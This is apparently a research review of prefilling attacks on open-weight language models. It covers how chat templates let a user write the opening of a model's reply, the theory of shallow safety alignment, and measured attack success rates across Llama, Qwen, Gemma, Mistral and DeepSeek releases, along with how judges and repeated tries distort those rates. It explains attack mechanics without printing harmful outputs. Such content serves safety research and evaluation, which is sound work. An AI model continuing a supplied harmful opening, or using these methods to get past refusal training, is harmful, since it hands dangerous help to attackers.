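# Prefilling Attacks on Open-Weight Language Models Across Successive Generations

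## What prefilling is and why open-weight models cannot rule it out

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of a language model's answer and lets the model continue, to get it to answer a request it would normally refuse. The attack requires no retraining or change to the request, only control over the text the model continues. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has that control. Open-weight models have trained parameters that anyone can download and run, and they include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and many models from Mistral and DeepSeek. Developers train most of these models to refuse dangerous requests, and since 2023 they have quickly replaced them with newer versions. Whether the newer versions resist prefilling better is a separate question from whether they refuse more often.

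### How a chat model writes an answer

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence, it calculates how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. Software outside the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back in, repeating the process for each token of the answer. The software's rule for picking, called decoding, can always take the most probable token or draw at random, with settings that make unlikely tokens rarer or more common.

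The model keeps no memory from one round to the next. Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, point out that the software creates the impression of a conversation by resending all the earlier messages with every request. Each token's probability depends only on the text so far. The model therefore processes a sentence it has just produced and a sentence that a person typed in its place in exactly the same way.

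Chat models also work by continuing a single sequence of tokens. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, the chat template is the fixed format that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Developers start from a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and train it further on conversations in this format. The markers differ even between models built from the same base. Mistral-7B-Instruct puts the user's message between opening and closing instruction markers, while Zephyr, built from the same Mistral base model, puts a marker with the speaker's role before every turn. After the user's message, the template usually adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model starts writing there. Without that marker, some models continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

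*ChatBug* (Jiang et al., 2024) argues that chat templates create a security weakness because the model has to follow the format and the user does not. Templates are often public, and those of downloadable models more or less have to be, since a model performs badly with the wrong markers. Anyone who knows the template can write past the end of the user's turn and begin the model's reply.

Safety training uses the same format. Developers show the model harmful requests together with refusals, or reward it for refusing and penalise it for complying. This usually produces a model that assigns high probability to refusal words immediately after a harmful request, according to *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026). Much of the training's effect can be confined to the first few words of the response, a weakness researchers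 call shallow alignment.

### Prefilling defined

Let $x$ be the request and $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ the tokens of the answer. In ordinary use a model $M$ draws token number $t$ from the distribution

$$P_M(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

The first token depends on the request alone, the second on the request and the first token, and so on. With a prefill, somebody other than the model fixes the first $k$ tokens, written $\hat{y}_1, \ldots, \hat{y}_k$. The first token that comes from the model is then number $k+1$:

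$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\,\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \ldots, \hat{y}_k).$$

Both formulas use the same $P_M$. A prefill changes only what the model conditions on, not its parameters or the request. The software skips sampling tokens 1 to $k$, where a refusal would normally start. From token $k+1$ onwards, sampling proceeds as usual, and there is still some probability that the model changes course at each token.

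LiteLLM, a programming library that passes requests on to many model providers, gives a harmless example of prefilling in its documentation page *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*. The model returns "won the FIFA World Cup in 2022", without a subject, because the caller had already supplied it. If the caller had supplied the wrong country, the most fluent continuation would be the same words, and the finished sentence would be false. The model could also break off and correct the mistake. Whether it does depends on what training has made probable after a bad start.

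Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, give the same definition but number every token in the conversation, including the template's markers. The marker for the assistant's turn has position $a$, the answer begins at $p$, and the model takes over at $p+k$. At position $a$ the model has processed the whole request and none of the supplied text, so researchers can record its reaction to the request before the prefill begins to affect it. Yang and colleagues also distinguish a short fixed prefill of a few words from a deep one that runs to several sentences or a good part of an answer. A model that resists a prefill with small $k$ may still fail when $k$ is large.

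Most prefilling serves ordinary purposes unrelated to attacks. An older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended it for skipping introductory remarks, holding a model to a data format such as JSON or XML, and keeping it in character during role-play. Prefilling a single opening brace was enough to make the model go straight to the JSON object. In DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*, the supplied opening is the first line of a Python code block, so that the model returns only code. Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* has the hosted version of Qwen finish a sentence about the coming of spring, and Huawei Cloud (2026) lists code completion, drafting and e-mail replies among the uses of the same function. Hugging Face builds prefilling into its standard software, where one routine continues the last message by default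 if it is an assistant message.

### Hosted and downloaded models

Users of a hosted model send requests to a company's servers and have no access to the parameters. The company assembles the token sequence, so it can refuse to put a user's words into the assistant's turn. It can also filter requests and answers, and close the accounts of people who misuse the service.

Providers differ in how far they use the first of these powers. When Brůna and colleagues compared the main interfaces in 2026, OpenAI's interface ignored any assistant turn that the user supplied and wrote a fresh reply. Google's native interface no longer accepted prefills for its Gemini 3 models, but a second interface, kept for compatibility with OpenAI's format, still did. DeepSeek's interface accepted prefills of both the answer and the reasoning stage, the marked text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer.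 Anthropic's interface accepted prefills for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the company has since moved towards refusing them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, launched on 5 February 2026, does not support prefilling, and a request to Claude Haiku 5.5, launched on 7 October 2026, can return an error if it contains a prefill. A week before the Opus launch, Anthropic had moved a feature that holds answers to a given data format out of testing, which gave customers who had used prefills for that purpose an alternative.

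None of this applies to a downloaded model. Whoever runs it assembles the token sequence and can use the template as published, alter it or leave it out. They also choose the decoding settings and can repeat a request any number of times without a company monitoring them. Even if Hugging Face removed prefilling from its software, a user could still write the sequence by hand, because the model accepts any sequence of tokens.

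Whoever runs a model can add inference-time safeguards around it, such as a filter on answers, and can also remove them. In-weight safeguards lie in the model's parameters and are downloaded with it. Struppek and colleagues argue that filters on a locally run model protect nothing, since the user can switch them off, and that an open-weight model must therefore rely mainly on its trained-in tendency to refuse. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, went further in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, calling the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless". Cappos is right about filters, but his claim is too strong for refusal training, which survives the download and stops people who simply type a harmful request. How well refusal training holds up when the user also writes the start of the answer has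 to be tested, and the results may differ between releases.

Brůna and colleagues recommend that serving software keep attackers out of the assistant's turn. They argue that a model's acceptance of earlier text as its own follows from how language models work, and that only retraining could remove it. They call the weakness a fixable problem of serving systems. This is sensible advice for hosted models, but when a model is downloaded, the attacker controls the serving software, so only retraining is left. A commercial host of an open-weight model can refuse prefills, but the user can then download the same parameters and run them elsewhere.

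A downloader can also edit a model's parameters to suppress refusal. Models edited this way are called abliterated, and CBS News found more than 8,000 results for that word in Hugging Face's library. A prefilling attack works without any such edit, on the model exactly as the developer released it, so it directly tests the developer's safety training.

### The releases, and what counts as a generation

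The main releases in the five families are these.

| Family | Releases |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | Llama 2 (2023), Llama 3 and 3.1 (2024), Llama 4 (2025) |
| Mistral (Mistral AI) | Mistral 7B (2023), with revised instruction-tuned versions up to 2024 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen2.5 (2024), Qwen3 (April 2025), its "2507" update (July 2025), Qwen3-Next (September 2025), Qwen3.5 (2026) |
| Gemma (Google) | Gemma and Gemma 2 (2024), Gemma 3 (2025), Gemma 4 (2026) |
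| DeepSeek | R1 (January 2025), its "0528" update (May 2025), V4 Flash (April 2026) |

A generation is a new version of a model family for which the developer trained a new base model and chose a new number. Llama 3 and Llama 4 are two generations, as are Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, but Llama 3.1 belongs to the Llama 3 generation. Dated updates such as 2507 and 0528 are later releases within a generation. Different sizes of a model also belong to the same generation, as do its "Thinking" variant, which writes out a reasoning stage, and its "Instruct" variant, which answers directly.

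Some models are hard to classify. Qwen3-Next has a new architecture but keeps the Qwen3 name, and it fits best as a late member of that generation. DeepSeek's smaller "distilled" versions of R1 are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on R1's output, so the base model and the final round of training come from different companies.

Studies have also covered the model families unevenly. Struppek and colleagues tested fifty models, including many from Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, but no Gemma or Mistral model as a target. Yang and colleagues tested only one small version of Gemma 4, alongside small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Any trend for Gemma or Mistral therefore has to be inferred from separate studies, which used different requests and scored the answers differently. Even within a family, a new generation brings several changes at once, often a new architecture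 and a reasoning stage along with new safety training, so comparing two generations does not show which change caused a difference.

### Refusing and recovering

Refusal and recovery correspond to the two formulas above. A model refuses when, given only the harmful request $x$, it samples the opening of a refusal. It recovers when, given $x$ and a harmful opening $\hat{y}_1, \ldots, \hat{y}_k$ written by someone else, it returns to refusal. Because these are different conditional distributions, training that raises the probability of refusal in the first case may do little in the second, particularly if the training data contained no answers that begin harmfully and then return to refusal.

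Brůna and colleagues sent DeepSeek V4 Flash 100 harmful requests through DeepSeek's own interface. Without a prefill, the model gave no harmful answers. With the same generic opening prefilled for every request, it gave a fully harmful answer for 19 requests, wrote more than a sentence of harmful text before breaking off for 22, and produced nothing harmful for the remaining 59. These figures are rough because DeepSeek V4 Flash itself judged the answers, although a human rater who checked 100 of its verdicts in a different condition agreed with 92 of them.

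Developers commonly report how often a new model refuses harmful requests, but only for requests without a prefill. If this refusal rate rises from one generation to the next while the model's ability to recover from a harmful start stays the same, the new model looks safer in the ordinary test, but a person who downloads it and writes the first line of its answer gets about as much help as before. A model with weak safety training answers many harmful requests even without a prefill, so a high attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer) is little evidence about its recovery unless researchers also ran the same requests without one. For Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek, the question is therefore whether recovery has improved between releases by more than the gain in ordinary refusal would account for.

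## Why a supplied opening weakens refusal

An attacker who writes the first words of a model's answer skips the part that safety training changed most. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) gives this explanation for prefilling and several other attacks. It calls the weakness shallow alignment and describes a model as deeply aligned if it can recover from a harmful start.

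A short calculation shows how a model can be safe in ordinary use and unsafe after a prefill. Let $h$ be a harmful answer to the request $x$, with first token $h_1$ and remainder $h_{>1}$. Then

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Training can make the product zero by making the first factor zero, even if the second stays at one. The model then never gives this answer to someone who only types the request. A prefill supplies $h_1$, so the attacker's chance of success depends only on the second factor.

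### A shortcut through the first words

Qi and colleagues first checked that such a shortcut exists. They gave the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark to Llama 2 7B and first-generation Gemma 7B, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The chat version of Llama 2 opened with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time, and Gemma opened with the same refusal phrase 96.7% of the time.

Base models, which have had no safety training, give far fewer harmful answers when a short refusal phrase is supplied as the start of every answer. Without the phrase, the Llama 2 base model answered 68.6% of the test requests harmfully and the Gemma base model 85.4%. With it, the rates fell to 2.1–16.4% for Llama 2 and 1.0–14.1% for Gemma, depending on the phrase. Base models have already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal. Safety training can therefore make a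 model look safe just by making the first words of a refusal likely.

### Comparing aligned and base models token by token

To find out whether the developers' training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each aligned model (the chat version, after safety training) with its base model at every position in an answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution lies from another. For every possible next token $v$, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between the aligned model's probability and the base model's. One then averages these logarithms, giving each token the weight that the aligned model assigns to it:

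$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(k) = \sum_{v} P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, h_{<k}) \, \log \frac{P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}.$$

Here $h_{<k}$ is the first $k-1$ tokens of a harmful answer. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every token, and it grows as their probabilities differ more.

As an invented example, suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that refuses and one that complies. At the first position, the aligned model gives the refusing token a probability of 95% and the base model gives it 20%, so the divergence between the models is about 1.34. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the probabilities are 22% and 20%, and the divergence is about 0.001. At that point, the safety training has almost no influence on the next token.

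Both models receive the same harmful text up to position $k$, as they would in a prefilling attack. Qi and colleagues obtained the harmful answers from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. For Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a later Llama generation, with the divergence for Llama 3.1 8B falling from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at late ones.

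A fine-tuning experiment also supports this explanation. Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Six training steps raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's probabilities changed most at the first few tokens of the answers.

### Why training leaves the later tokens alone

Training data are part of the explanation. People who write example answers to harmful requests refuse at once, and they do not normally write half of a harmful answer and then stop. In reinforcement learning, developers score answers that the model produces. Once the model opens nearly all of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, answers that begin harmfully are rarely scored, so the model is rarely penalized for what it writes after a harmful opening. Preference data, which pair a better answer with a worse one, have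 a similar imbalance. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the difference between the two answers often lies in the early tokens.

Bach and colleagues look at the training signal itself. For each token of a training answer, the training software computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the parameter change that would make this token more probable. The size at position $t$ is

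$$\left\| \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right\|_2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Bach and colleagues argue that it is large for early tokens and fades for later ones, for two reasons. An early token depends on a short stretch of text, whereas the signal for a later token has to pass through a long context that dilutes it. Early tokens also affect every prediction after them, so the parameters behind them collect adjustments from many positions, while a late token contributes only to its own. Safety training therefore stops partway, and the later parts of an answer keep the habits of the base model.

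To look for these leftovers in finished models, they measured KL divergence and counted "base-favoured tokens", to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. In harmful contexts they found about 45 at the first positions and 35 from the fifteenth onwards, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless ones. This is weak support, because the count falls along the answer and they have to interpret a high early count as competition between old and new habits and a lower late count as unfinished learning. The count also falls in harmless conversations, so some of the pattern is unrelated to safety. Most of the tokens were punctuation and formatting. They also compared mismatched models, the base model of Llama 3.1 and the chat version of Llama 3.

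The intervention they tried is more persuasive. While Llama 3.1 8B was writing, they lowered the score of each token that its base model preferred more strongly, in proportion to the difference. Prefilling attacks with four supplied tokens then succeeded 0.2% of the time instead of 47.5%, and most general-ability scores moved by no more than a point or two. Pushing the model away from its base model at every position evidently stops the attack. This fits the idea that training left the base model only partly transformed, but the intervention would also work if the later tokens had stayed unchanged for some reason other than a fading gradient.

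*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why safety training may have less effect on later tokens. In supervised training, the gradient on the score of the correct next token is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. The factor is 0.95 for a token at 5% and 0.01 for one at 99%. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, the base model can already predict how it continues, so the later tokens teach it little. Lyu and colleagues measured $p$ in the base models of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. It rose sharply after the first positions and levelled off at around 0.5. Their theorem assumes values close to 1, and they acknowledge that the measurement supports only a weaker version. An average of 0.5 still leaves half the maximum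 gradient, so predictability can explain why later tokens provide a weaker training signal, but hardly why they would provide none.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a stronger conclusion by proof. Let $H_t$ be the expected harmfulness of the finished answer, given its first $t$ tokens. In training that penalises expected harm, position $t$ contributes

$$G_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(H_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\big].$$

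If the opening has already determined whether the answer will be harmful, $H_t$ is the same whichever token comes next, so the covariance is zero and training changes nothing at that position. Young concludes that shallow alignment is the best solution to the standard objective, and that longer or better training of the same kind would not deepen it.

Training a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals can help distinguish these explanations. If distance from the start of the answer weakens the signal by itself, this training should also work poorly. If the signal is weak because a later refusal is predictable or doesn't affect the outcome, the signal should return, because a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer is unexpected and changes the outcome. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama 2 this way, and prefilling attacks then succeeded less than 5% of the time.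 This favours Lyu and Young over the idea that late positions are inherently hard to train.

Young's claim that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment also looks too strong. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary preference training with a staged version. Across three models, average suppression of unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of unsafe answers rose from 3.3 with the ordinary version to 9.0 with the staged one, and resistance to prefilling also improved. Young's formula averages over answers that the model itself produces, but preference training also uses complete rejected answers from a fixed dataset, so harmful tokens deep in an answer enter the calculation.

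### A worked example of recovery

As an invented example, suppose a prefill has started a harmful answer that would run to 20 sentences, and the model has the same chance $r$ of switching to a refusal at each one. It completes the answer with probability $(1-r)^{20}$, which is about 36% at $r = 5\%$ and about 1% at $r = 20\%$. Quadrupling $r$ therefore cuts the completion rate by a factor of about thirty.

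The length of the answer matters as much as the model does. When a harmful answer needs only five sentences, the same two models complete it 77% and 33% of the time, so a test of requests with short answers would make both look much more vulnerable. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a complete answer, someone who runs a downloaded model 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one.

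A real model's chance of turning back from a harmful answer may vary over the course of the answer. A shallowly aligned model might turn back at the first sentence 60% of the time and never after that. It would complete 40% of the harmful answers it began, whatever their length, and all of them if the attacker supplied the first sentence. Young therefore defines a model as recoverable to a given depth only if its chance of moving towards refusal stays above a fixed minimum at every position up to that depth, so a high chance at the start does not make up for a low one later.

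### Prefill length and newer models

If safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens, attack success should climb steeply as the attacker supplies those tokens and then level off. Qi and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 2, where success rose from near zero without a prefill to 42.1% with five harmful tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty. For Llama 3.1 8B, Bach and colleagues report success rates of 47.5% with four tokens and 90.1% with a full-length prefill.

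Most models almost never refuse after very long prefills. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) supplied between 25 and 2,500 tokens of harmful text. A 25-token prefill cut refusals on one set of requests from nearly 100% to below 10%. After 500 tokens, Gemma 2 9B refused no more than 1.3% of the requests in any of four sets. They checked only the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so a model that started refusing later would count as having failed.

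The account fits less well with the level at which Llama 2's curve flattens. With forty harmful tokens in place, the aligned model gave a harmful answer 57.0% of the time, while its base model did so 68.6% of the time with no prefill. Some effect of the safety training must therefore have survived past the opening, so "a few tokens deep" describes where most of the effect lies, but not all of it.

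If this account is right, more refusal training of the usual kind does not help newer models. A model should recover better only if its developer has changed what it learns about later tokens, for example by training it on answers that begin to comply and then refuse. In the baseline tests by Bach and colleagues, the newer release in each family did worse (90.1% for Llama 3.1 against 23.0% for Llama 2, and 96.1% for Qwen3 against 85.9% for Qwen2.5), though four small models cannot establish a trend.

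A developer could also move the point at which the model decides. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the conversation and commits to a decision before it replies. Its divergence from an unaligned model spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades, so the early peak in Llama 2 and Gemma results from how their developers trained them. The design is limited for open-weight models because anyone who controls the model's text can overwrite the decision. When the researchers did this, the safety of the reply shifted in the direction they chose. Training also made the reply itself more resistant.

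### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

An experiment by Lyu and colleagues gives the strongest evidence that depth is only part of the problem. They let an answer begin as a proper refusal, inserted a short harmful passage at a random point, and had the model continue. This succeeded more than 75% of the time against the chat version of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. In a version of Llama 2 with some additional refusal training, a 25-token passage succeeded 76.6% of the time when inserted in the middle of a refusal and 75.3% at the start, so having already begun to refuse did not protect the model.

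This result contradicts the idea that a model settles whether to refuse in its first few words. It agrees with the KL measurements, because a model that behaves like its base model at later positions will continue whatever text it finds there. It also points to a limit of safety training that extends deeper into the answer from its start. After Lyu and colleagues trained Llama 2 to recover from harmful openings, 25-token attacks at the start succeeded 3.8% of the time, but the same passages placed inside a refusal succeeded 18.4% of the time.

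*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tests whether a prefill defeats a safety mechanism or benefits from ordinary text continuation. In a small Qwen2.5 base model with no safety tuning, Kwon blocked the first part of the continuation from attending to the supplied words, where attention is the process by which a model draws on earlier tokens. The share of harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. So a prefill has much the same effect on a model without safety training. However, Kwon found a small additional effect specific to the safety-tuned version, and the main experiments used models of at most 3.8 billion parameters.

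### Whether the model still registers harm

A model may continue a harmful answer even when it carries a clear internal signal that the request was harmful. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that works on the numbers a model computes as it processes text, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A one-line prefill cut refusal in Qwen2.5 1.5B from 100% to 3% of harmful requests. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), the probe's average score was 0.975 for harmful requests the model answered after the prefill, 0.966 for those it refused without one, and 0.055 for harmless requests. Three other small models from the Qwen, SmolLM and Phi families gave similar results.

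Kwon points out that part of this finding is true by construction, because the probe is applied to the model's state at the end of the request, before the prefill can affect it. A weaker prefill was more informative. With it, the model refused 41 requests and answered 29, and requests with higher harm scores were more likely to be refused. The link was moderate. The score separated the two groups with an AUC (an accuracy measure) of 0.63 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. The harm signal still had some influence, but a full-strength prefill overrode it. The probe is narrow, since it gave differently worded unsafe requests an average score of only 0.49.

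Other jailbreaks, which change the request, have mixed effects on the model's internal harmfulness signal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that some suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal intact, while persuasive rewording can make the model represent a harmful request as harmless. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) also reports that jailbreaks reduced the harmfulness signal, most of all in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B. *HARC* (2026) finds that the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B diverge most in the late layers.

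Once a harmful answer is under way, the strength of the internal signal that it is harmful depends on where the signal is measured. Zhang and colleagues sampled models' internal states every 25 tokens along harmful and harmless answers. In the state at the last token written, from which the model chooses the next one, the two kinds of answer became harder to tell apart as the text grew longer. But when they inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn at the same points, a simple classifier on the state at that marker separated harmful from harmless answers with more than 99.5% accuracy, in models from several families including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek.

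This does not establish that the model detects harm as it complies, because the marker may prompt an assessment of the text so far that would not otherwise happen. Zhang and colleagues think the marker carries information about harm because refusal training places it directly before so many refusals, and their defence reinserts it. In an ordinary prefilled answer, the marker appears only once, before the supplied words, and the model continues from internal states that are similar for harmful and harmless text.

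## How attack success is counted, and where judges disagree

An attack success rate depends on several choices that the final percentage does not show. Researchers pick a set of harmful requests, send each one to the model a certain number of times, and have a judge, usually another model, score every answer. They then decide which scores count as a success and combine the results into one rate. Two careful studies of the same model can make different choices at every step and report very different rates.

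*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often compare attack success rates that aren't comparable, which is like calling one drug better than another because its two-year survival rate is higher than the other's three-year rate. For a fair comparison, the rates must estimate the same quantity, and the judge must measure what the researchers mean by success. Comparisons between generations of a model family have to meet both conditions.

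### Two sets of harmful requests

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine ran their prefilling tests on two public sets of requests. The main one, ClearHarm, has 179 requests about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (*ClearHarm*, 2025) built it at the research organisation FAR.AI by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, propose categories of request that a model should refuse and then write examples. They wanted "single-use" requests, which ask for information that only helps someone do harm, so a model should refuse them however they are worded. Gleave worked on both ClearHarm and the prefilling study.

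The other set, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests in six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crime, hate and harassment, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. For *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) wrote about 70% of the requests and took the rest from earlier collections. They kept only requests that the major providers' models refused at the time and that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, which makes the answers easy to check.

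StrongREJECT and ClearHarm each have a weakness that the other partly covers. Hollinsworth and colleagues object that many StrongREJECT requests have a harmless version that gives the person asking much the same benefit. For example, if the word "hate" is removed from a request for a bot that automates hate speech, any model may answer it. Souly and colleagues criticise requests written by language models as repetitive or badly posed, and a language model wrote ClearHarm.

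Neither set is large. Souly and colleagues calculate that 313 requests are enough to estimate a success rate to within about five percentage points, with 90% confidence, in the worst case. The same calculation for 179 requests gives about six points, so a gap of a few points between two models with success rates near 50% may be due to chance.

The choice of request set can matter far more than that. When Struppek and colleagues sent each request 115 times, without a prefill, to the May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1, the model gave at least one clearly harmful answer to 83.2% of the ClearHarm requests and 21.7% of the StrongREJECT ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues found ClearHarm harder for attackers, but that evidently does not hold for every model.

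### Why a missing refusal is not a success

The simplest judge checks an answer against a list of refusal phrases and counts it as a success if it contains none of them. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, applied this test to an attack that translates a request into languages such as Zulu or Hmong and translates the answer back. On Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, with 50 requests each, keyword matching gave a success rate of 96.0%. When a Qwen3 model scored the same attack using StrongREJECT's written criteria, the rate was 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 were translations of the request, which neither refused it nor helped with it.

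Souly and colleagues measured this error against human judgment. Five people rated 1,361 answers, produced with 17 attack methods, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). On average, keyword matching scored the answers 0.48 higher than the human raters did. It also ranked the attacks badly, with a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

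Their own scorer has a language model decide whether the answer refuses and rate how specific and how convincing it is. It rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer that is completely vague and unconvincing. This scorer was off by 0.01 on average. Researchers must still choose a threshold for success. An answer with a specificity of 0.5 and a convincingness of 0.75 scores 0.625, which is a success at the threshold of 0.5 used in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, but a failure at 0.8.

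Keyword matching is especially unreliable for prefilling because it can err in both directions. A model may continue a prefill with something useless that contains no refusal phrase, which is then counted as a successful attack. It may also write out harmful instructions and then apologise, which is then counted as a refusal.

### From single answers to a rate

Struppek and colleagues used StrongREJECT's requests but not its scorer. They tested 23 prefilling strategies with five variants each, so each model received every request 115 times. This produced 20,585 answers per model on ClearHarm alone.

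Two judges scored each answer. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies a written policy, rated from 0 to 5 how much the answer would help someone carry out the harmful act, and the researchers divided this rating by five. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba, labelled each answer harmful (1) or not (0). The judges saw the request and the model's continuation but not the prefill, so the attacker's prefilled text did not count toward the score.

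An answer succeeds if its score is at least 0.8. For GPT-OSS-Safeguard that means 4 out of 5, which the policy defines as detailed guidance that is very likely to work. Write $S(r,a,v)=1$ if variant $v$ of strategy $a$ succeeds on request $r$, and 0 if it does not. With $\mathcal{R}$ as the set of requests, the two main rates are

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r} \max_{a,v} S(r,a,v), \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_{a} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r} \max_{v} S(r,a,v).$$

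Any-strategy ASR is the share of requests for which at least one of the 115 answers succeeds. Best-strategy ASR is the highest success rate of any single strategy, with five tries per request. If strategy A works on requests 1 to 6 out of ten and strategy B works on requests 6 to 10, best-strategy ASR is 60% and any-strategy ASR is 100%.

Any-strategy ASR describes an attacker who tries every strategy on the list and can recognise a good answer among 115. Best-strategy ASR describes an attacker who uses a single strategy and already knows which one works best on the model. It slightly overstates the attack's success because the researchers choose the best strategy using the same requests on which they report results.

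Either rate can use one judge or both. Strict ASR uses the lower of the two judges' scores for each answer, so an answer counts as a success only if both judges score it 0.8 or above. Struppek and colleagues use strict ASR for their main results.

### What repeated tries do to a rate

If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

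$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

A model that answers a harmful request 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering at least once in 5 tries, and the same model has about a 69% chance in 115 tries.

Real requests differ in difficulty, which weakens the effect. Suppose the model answers half of the requests 2% of the time and never answers the other half. The average success rate per try is still 1%, but after 115 tries per request only about 45% of the requests have succeeded. If the model always answers one request in a hundred and never answers the rest, the rate stays at 1% however many times each request is tried. All these cases give the same average rate of 1% when each request is tried once.

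Nguyen and colleagues tested how repeated attempts affect the success rate. They sent 50 harmful requests to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, with no attack, at an ordinary randomness setting. With one try per request, no answer counted as a success. With 100 tries per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 50% of the requests according to the Qwen3 judge, and to all of them according to keyword matching. One of the researchers read the answers and estimated the figure at about 42%, using personal judgment rather than fixed criteria.

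Unequal numbers of tries can also reverse a comparison. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna 7B, one that rewrites the request and one that wraps it in a story. When the rewriting attack could collect up to 25 answers per request and the story attack only one, their success rates were 64% and 32%. When each could collect at most five, the rates were 16% and 66%. The change also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

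Struppek and colleagues therefore gave their no-prefill baseline the same 115 tries per request. To match best-strategy ASR, they split these tries into 23 groups of five and reported the highest group rate. Matching this selection step matters because picking the highest of 23 rates inflates the result even when the groups differ only by chance. If a model answers on 1% of tries, a typical group of five would succeed on about 5% of 179 requests, and the best of 23 groups on about 8%.

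Llama 3.1 405B shows why the matched baseline is needed. With prefills, the chat version had a strict any-strategy ASR of 97.2% on ClearHarm, but repeating each request 115 times without a prefill already reached 67.0%, so the prefills added 30 points. In the five-try comparison they added much more, raising the rate from 23.5% to 91.1%.

Repeated tries also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful will, over 50 tries, count the attack as successful on about 39.5% of requests even if no answer is harmful. Over 115 tries, the figure would be about 69%. Requiring two judges to agree on the same answer protects well against this if their mistakes are unrelated. Two judges that each err 1% of the time would both err on the same answer once in 10,000, which would produce false successes on only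 about 1% of requests over 115 tries. The protection is much weaker if both judges tend to misjudge the same kinds of answers.

### One model, three success rates

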